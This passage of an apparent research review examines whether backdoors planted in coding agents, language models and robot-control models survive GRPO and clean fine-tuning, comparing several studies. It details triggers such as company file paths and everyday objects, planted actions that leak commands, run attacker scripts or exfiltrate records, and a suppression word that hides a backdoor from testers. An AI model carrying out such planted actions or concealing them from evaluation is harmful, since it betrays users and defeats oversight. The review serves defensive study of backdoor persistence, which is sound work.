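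In *Kerkoporta* (Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026), the attacker runs both stages of training. Supervised training on poisoned demonstrations planted the backdoor in two coding agents but also made them worse at ordinary work. A short run of GRPO on 100 to 200 coding tasks was meant to repair that damage. The trigger was a made-up keyword that ordinary tasks would not contain. In the main comparison, the planted action was to install a program that leaks the user's commands. Syros and colleagues measured attack success in five software projects that the agents had not seen in training.

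The table shows these results alongside those of Zhan and colleagues, whose coding agents had already lost most of their backdoor during supervised training. The task score is the percentage of tasks completed, except for Syros and colleagues, whose score is the average reward on a set of terminal tasks.

| Experiment | Task score, before and after GRPO | Attack success, before and after GRPO |
|---|---|---|
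| Boisvert and colleagues, 7 billion parameters | 35.4 → 45.3 | 99.7% → 99.6% |
| Syros and colleagues, 4 billion | 24.1 → 35.6 | 94.8% → 96.2% |
| Syros and colleagues, 9 billion | 35.8 → 36.5 | 84.1% → 83.8% |
| Zhan and colleagues, 3 billion | 6.7 → 6.7 | 8% → 7% |
| Zhan and colleagues, 7 billion | 6.7 → 9.0 | 20% → 20% |
| Zhan and colleagues, 30 billion | 5.3 → 4.7 | 7% → 8% |

Attack success changed by at most 1.4 percentage points in every row. But a backdoor's survival is informative only if the agent learned something during online training, and three of the six agents learned almost nothing by this measure. The shop agent and the smaller *Kerkoporta* agent provide the best evidence because both improved by about 10 points and kept their backdoors.

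Syros and colleagues conclude that GRPO recovers most or all of the lost ability. That is fair for the smaller agent, which ended above its original score of 31.0 on the terminal tasks and close to its original score on a second set of software tasks. The larger agent's average scores hardly changed during GRPO. On the second set, it scored 54.3 before poisoning, 47.4 after poisoning and 47.3 after GRPO. Its scores recover only if the comparison excludes attempts that ran out of time. Syros and colleagues also note that an attacker who runs the online stage can shape the reward to keep the backdoor working. Their result therefore applies to an honest developer only if the agents trained on the plain task reward.

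A steady attack success rate can also hide some weakening of the backdoor. Zhan and colleagues generated one answer per test prompt, always choosing the model's most probable next token. If the probability of starting the planted command fell from 99% to 60%, the model would still choose it every time. The shop agent's rate, at 99.7%, had almost no room to rise, and it may likewise have stayed steady even if the probability of the planted behavior fell moderately.

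Reinforcement learning without the trigger sometimes seems to strengthen a backdoor. In an earlier version of Zhan and colleagues' experiment, the attacker's and the developer's training sets shared some data. The 7-billion-parameter model's attack success rose from 41% to 44% with the trigger at a random point in the task, and from 51% to 70% with the trigger at the earliest possible point. With 100 test prompts, the second rise is too large to be explained by the choice of prompts, but another training run might not reproduce it. Zhan and colleagues do not settle on a cause. In the later version, which used separate data, the same model's attack success with the trigger at the earliest point was 2% both before and after reinforcement learning.

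### A backdoor from before the agent existed

Hu and colleagues planted their backdoor much earlier, in the web text a model first learns language from. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens (short pieces of text), 0.1% of which were poisoned. They then turned each model into a command-line agent in three stages without poisoned data: supervised fine-tuning, preference training on pairs of better and worse answers, and GRPO on 200 command-line tasks. The planted action was a command that downloads and runs an attacker's script.

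They tested two triggers. One was a rare string of symbols that an attacker would have to place in something the agent reads. The other was any file path containing the name of a particular company, which the company's own staff might type in an ordinary request. In the first three columns of results, a test prompt counts as a success if the agent wrote the planted command at least once in 32 attempts. The last column gives the share of single attempts that succeeded.

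| Trigger and model size | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | After GRPO | After GRPO, per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company path, 0.6 billion | 14.2% | 15.4% | 13.1% | 0.7% |
| Company path, 1.7 billion | 55.9% | 56.0% | 51.9% | 10.9% |
| Company path, 4 billion | 92.0% | 91.3% | 92.7% | 50.9% |
| Rare string, 0.6 billion | 3.1% | 3.9% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| Rare string, 1.7 billion | 6.8% | 6.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
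| Rare string, 4 billion | 13.1% | 13.8% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

GRPO lowered attack success in five of the six cases, and weaker backdoors lost a larger share of it. The weakest lost 46% of its success rate, and the strongest lost none. Part of this pattern may come from allowing 32 attempts, since a backdoor that works half the time could weaken considerably and still succeed at least once. But the success rate per attempt followed a similar pattern. For the company path, it fell from 13.6% to 10.9% in the middle-sized model during GRPO and rose from 48.3% to 50.9% in the largest.

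These figures are averages over three training runs, which differed widely. For the company path and the middle-sized model, the final rate ranged from 24.4% to 83.5%. A developer who tested one model could therefore find either a weak or a strong backdoor after the same training.

The company path also shows how an attacker can choose a trigger that almost never appears in training but often appears in use. The command-line tasks came from a public collection that is unlikely to mention the company. On the company's computers, the trigger could appear every day without any action by the attacker.

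#### Larger models

Hu and colleagues' larger models had stronger backdoors and kept a larger share of that strength through GRPO, which agrees with *Sleeper Agents*. The other experiments don't show this trend. Zhan and colleagues' backdoor ended up strongest in the middle-sized model, although the largest model came from a different family. In *Kerkoporta*, the smaller agent had the stronger backdoor both before and after GRPO.

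Model size may matter partly because it affects how well a model learns the backdoor to begin with. With the same share of poisoned demonstrations, Boisvert and colleagues' trigger worked 47.0% of the time in a 3-billion-parameter model and 99.7% of the time in the 7-billion-parameter one. Models of 14 and 32 billion parameters were no different from the 7-billion-parameter one.

### Would the rewards have corrected the planted action?

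Even if the shop agent had encountered its trigger during GRPO, the reward might not have discouraged the planted action. The agent can send a customer's records to the attacker, then complete the request and earn the full reward. Boisvert and colleagues argue that rewards based only on the outcome are therefore unlikely to remove such a backdoor and might even reinforce it.

Other planted actions would reduce the agent's reward. Boisvert and colleagues also trained a web-browsing agent to leave for an attacker's website when it saw the trigger. The trigger worked 69% of the time, and the agent then completed only 5% of its tasks. Hu and colleagues' agent has a single turn to give the right command, so it would fail the task if it gave a planted command instead. Zhan and colleagues' agent had up to 15 turns to repair a program, and sending the credentials would use one of them, so the true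 reward would penalise that backdoor only weakly.

Even a strong penalty on the planted command might not help much if the backdoor is reliable, because GRPO compares attempts at the same task. If every attempt in a group contains the command, the penalty lowers all their scores equally and has no effect on training. With eight attempts per group and an attack success rate of 99.7%, only 2.4% of triggered groups would contain an attempt without the command. With a success rate of 20%, about 83% would contain attempts of both kinds. A developer who included the trigger in training could therefore correct a weak backdoor much faster than a reliable one, for much the same reason that a confident PPO policy changes slowly.

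### Clean demonstrations can weaken what rewards leave alone

Supervised training on clean data also leaves out the trigger, but its effects vary far more. After the supervised stage that removed most of their backdoor, Zhan and colleagues kept training the 7-billion-parameter model to see whether the rest would go:

- A further 3,100 updates on the same demonstrations lowered attack success from 20% to 17%.
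- Another 800 updates on those demonstrations left it at 16%.
- When they instead switched from the 17% model to demonstrations it had not seen, attack success fell to 2% after 3,100 updates.

Clean training on new demonstrations nearly eliminated this backdoor, but it is unclear whether using new data was the reason. The new demonstrations recorded failed attempts at the tasks, and the training run was longer than the one on the old data. Zhan and colleagues did not measure whether the agent could still perform the tasks afterwards.

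Boisvert and colleagues found much less weakening. They fine-tuned poisoned shop agents on up to 5,000 clean examples, mostly general ones about using software tools, and attack success stayed above 90%. In a web-browsing agent, it stayed at 100% even though the clean data came from the same collection as the poisoned data. The original training sets were 50% poisoned for the shop agents and 25% for the browsing agent, so these backdoors may have been unusually strong. The clean fine-tuning was probably also shorter than Zhan and colleagues' 3,000 updates, at least for the shop agents.

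*Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (Cui, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier kinds of backdoor lost 50% to 70% of their effectiveness over several rounds of clean fine-tuning. Fine-tuning methods designed to prevent forgetting tended to preserve the backdoors too.

Cui and colleagues also compared two backdoors in models that judge whether film reviews are positive. Both backdoors worked every time at first. Both models then trained on the same clean reviews, which did not contain the trigger. One backdoor's success rate fell to 70%, while the other's stayed at 100%. The difference between them was how closely the gradient for the clean task agreed with the gradient for the planted behaviour. On a scale where 1 means that the two gradients point the same way, agreement was 0.20 for the backdoor that fell to 70% and 0.60 for the one that stayed at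 100%.

### Robots after supervised fine-tuning

A vision-language-action model turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Developers train one large model on many recorded demonstrations, and users then adapt it to their own robot and tasks. *Inject Once Survive Later* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a backdoor in the original model survives that adaptation. Its attack, INFUSE, uses an everyday object as the trigger, such as a blue mug on the table.

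The users' fine-tuning in this study was supervised, so the model learned to reproduce the movements in clean demonstrations and received no rewards for its own attempts. Afterward, INFUSE had an average attack success rate of 95.3% on LIBERO, a collection of simulated tasks for a robot arm, compared with 31.7% for BadVLA, an earlier attack. Testing on clean fine-tuning puts BadVLA at a disadvantage because its design assumes that the attacker can influence the users' fine-tuning.

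These percentages do not count how often the robot made a planted movement. They come from how often it completed its task:

attack score = (1 − T_backdoored / T_clean) × (N_backdoored / N_clean)

T is the task success rate with the trigger present, and N is the rate without it. The denominators are the same rates for a clean model fine-tuned for the same tasks. In one set of tasks, the INFUSE robot succeeded 95.6% of the time without the trigger mug and 2.0% with it, while the clean robot succeeded 96.9% and 96.2% of the time, which gives a score of 96.6%.

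The formula also counts poor performance in general as a successful attack. In one comparison, a backdoored robot completed 76.0% of its tasks without the trigger and 77.5% with it. The trigger did no harm, but the score was still 15.3% because the clean robot did better in both conditions. The relative drop avoids this problem. The table averages both measures over four sets of tasks. Its middle rows are from an experiment where Zhou and colleagues planted the same kind of backdoor in different parts of the network.

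| Backdoor | Attack score | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|
| INFUSE, in parts that fine-tuning changes little | 95.3% | 96.7% |
| Same backdoor in the whole network | 42.2% | 42.0% |
| Same backdoor in parts that fine-tuning changes a lot | 10.8% | 2.7% |
| BadVLA | 31.7% | 27.5% |

On a real robot arm, the scores were 79.8% for INFUSE and 36.6% for BadVLA. This evidence is weaker because the clean robot completed only 29.3% of its tasks on average, so there was less room for the trigger to reduce performance.

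Online reinforcement learning could have a different effect, partly because a robot practising in a real kitchen would probably come across a blue mug and could learn from its failures there.

### When an instruction switches the backdoor off

*When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off* (Syeda and Elmahallawy, 2026) studies backdoors in robot models that can be suppressed without being removed. The attacker trains the model to respond to a physical trigger only when the written instruction contains a certain word. With another word in the instruction, the robot behaves normally even when the physical trigger is present. The model's parameters are the same in both cases, so the backdoor remains and works again as soon as the instruction changes.

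They built two backdoors with this switch and tested them on two tasks, sorting cubes and moving objects. With the activating word, attack success ranged from 63% to 71%. With the suppressing word, attack success was zero, and the robot's movements matched normal behaviour in 86% to 95% of tests.

The switch could mislead someone checking whether fine-tuning removed a backdoor. A tester who knew about the physical trigger but used the suppressing word in the instruction would measure an attack success rate of zero both before and after fine-tuning. To tell suppression from removal, the tester has to keep the parameters fixed and vary the instruction.

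The switch could also protect the backdoor during online training. If the robot encountered the physical trigger without the activating word, it would usually behave well and earn a good reward, so training would have no mistake to correct. The robot would reveal the planted action only when the trigger and the word appeared together.

### The trigger's absence or small changes to the model

Backdoors might survive reinforcement learning because the trigger never appears during training, which is the three-premise argument about unvisited states. They might also survive because reinforcement learning changes the model very little, which fits the finding in *RL's Razor* that it tends to stay close to the starting model. Both explanations predict the same result in the GRPO experiments, where the trigger was absent and the changes to the model were probably small.

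With Adam, each update moves a parameter by at most about the learning rate, so the number of updates multiplied by the highest learning rate gives an approximate limit on how far any parameter can move.

| Training stage | Updates | Highest learning rate | Approximate limit | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhan and colleagues, supervised, 7 billion parameters | 3,000 | 0.00005 | 0.15 | 100% → 20% |
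| Zhan and colleagues, GRPO, same model | 150 | 0.0000005 | 0.000075 | 20% → 20% |
| Hu and colleagues, supervised, 4 billion, company path | about 11,200 | 0.00004 | 0.45 | 30.2% → 92.0% |
| Hu and colleagues, GRPO, same model | up to about 250 | 0.00002 | 0.005 | 91.3% → 92.7% |

In Zhan and colleagues' experiment, supervised training could move a parameter 2,000 times as far as GRPO could. That difference alone might explain why supervised training removed most of the backdoor and GRPO left it unchanged. Hu and colleagues' GRPO stage could move parameters tens of times as far as Zhan and colleagues' could, and it lowered attack success for the weaker backdoors. *Kerkoporta* used only 12 to 22 rounds of GRPO, with a learning rate of 0.000001.

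The penalty for moving away from the starting model cannot fully explain why backdoors survive. Syros and colleagues switched it off to avoid holding the agent near its damaged state, and the backdoor still survived. Their training may have been too brief to move the agent far.

Whether a backdoor survives depends on how training affects the planted response, as in Cui and colleagues' comparison of two backdoors under the same clean training. The size of the change to the model is not decisive either. Hu and colleagues' supervised stage allowed the model to change more than any other training in the table, and attack success tripled. Before that stage, the model could seldom act on the association it had picked up from the web text, because it had not learned the format in which an agent receives requests and gives commands. The clean training taught it that format.

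The INFUSE experiment comes closest to separating the two explanations. All three placements used the same architecture and the same clean demonstrations, with no trigger present, but the trigger's effect afterward ranged from almost nothing to a nearly complete loss of performance. If the trigger's absence were enough to preserve a backdoor, all three should have survived. The comparison covers only results after fine-tuning, so some of the gap could come from backdoors that were weaker from the start. The training was also supervised, so the experiment doesn't show what reinforcement learning would do with larger changes.

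Researchers could test this directly by training four copies of one backdoored agent with GRPO on the same tasks, two of them gently and two at a much higher learning rate. In each pair, one copy would see the trigger in some tasks and be penalized for taking the planted action, while the other would never see the trigger. The researchers would record how far each copy's parameters moved and train clean agents in the same way as controls. If the backdoor disappeared from both strongly trained copies while they remained good at their tasks, gentle training would explain its survival in the existing experiments better than the missing trigger would. If it disappeared only from the copies that saw the trigger, the trigger's absence would be the better explanation.
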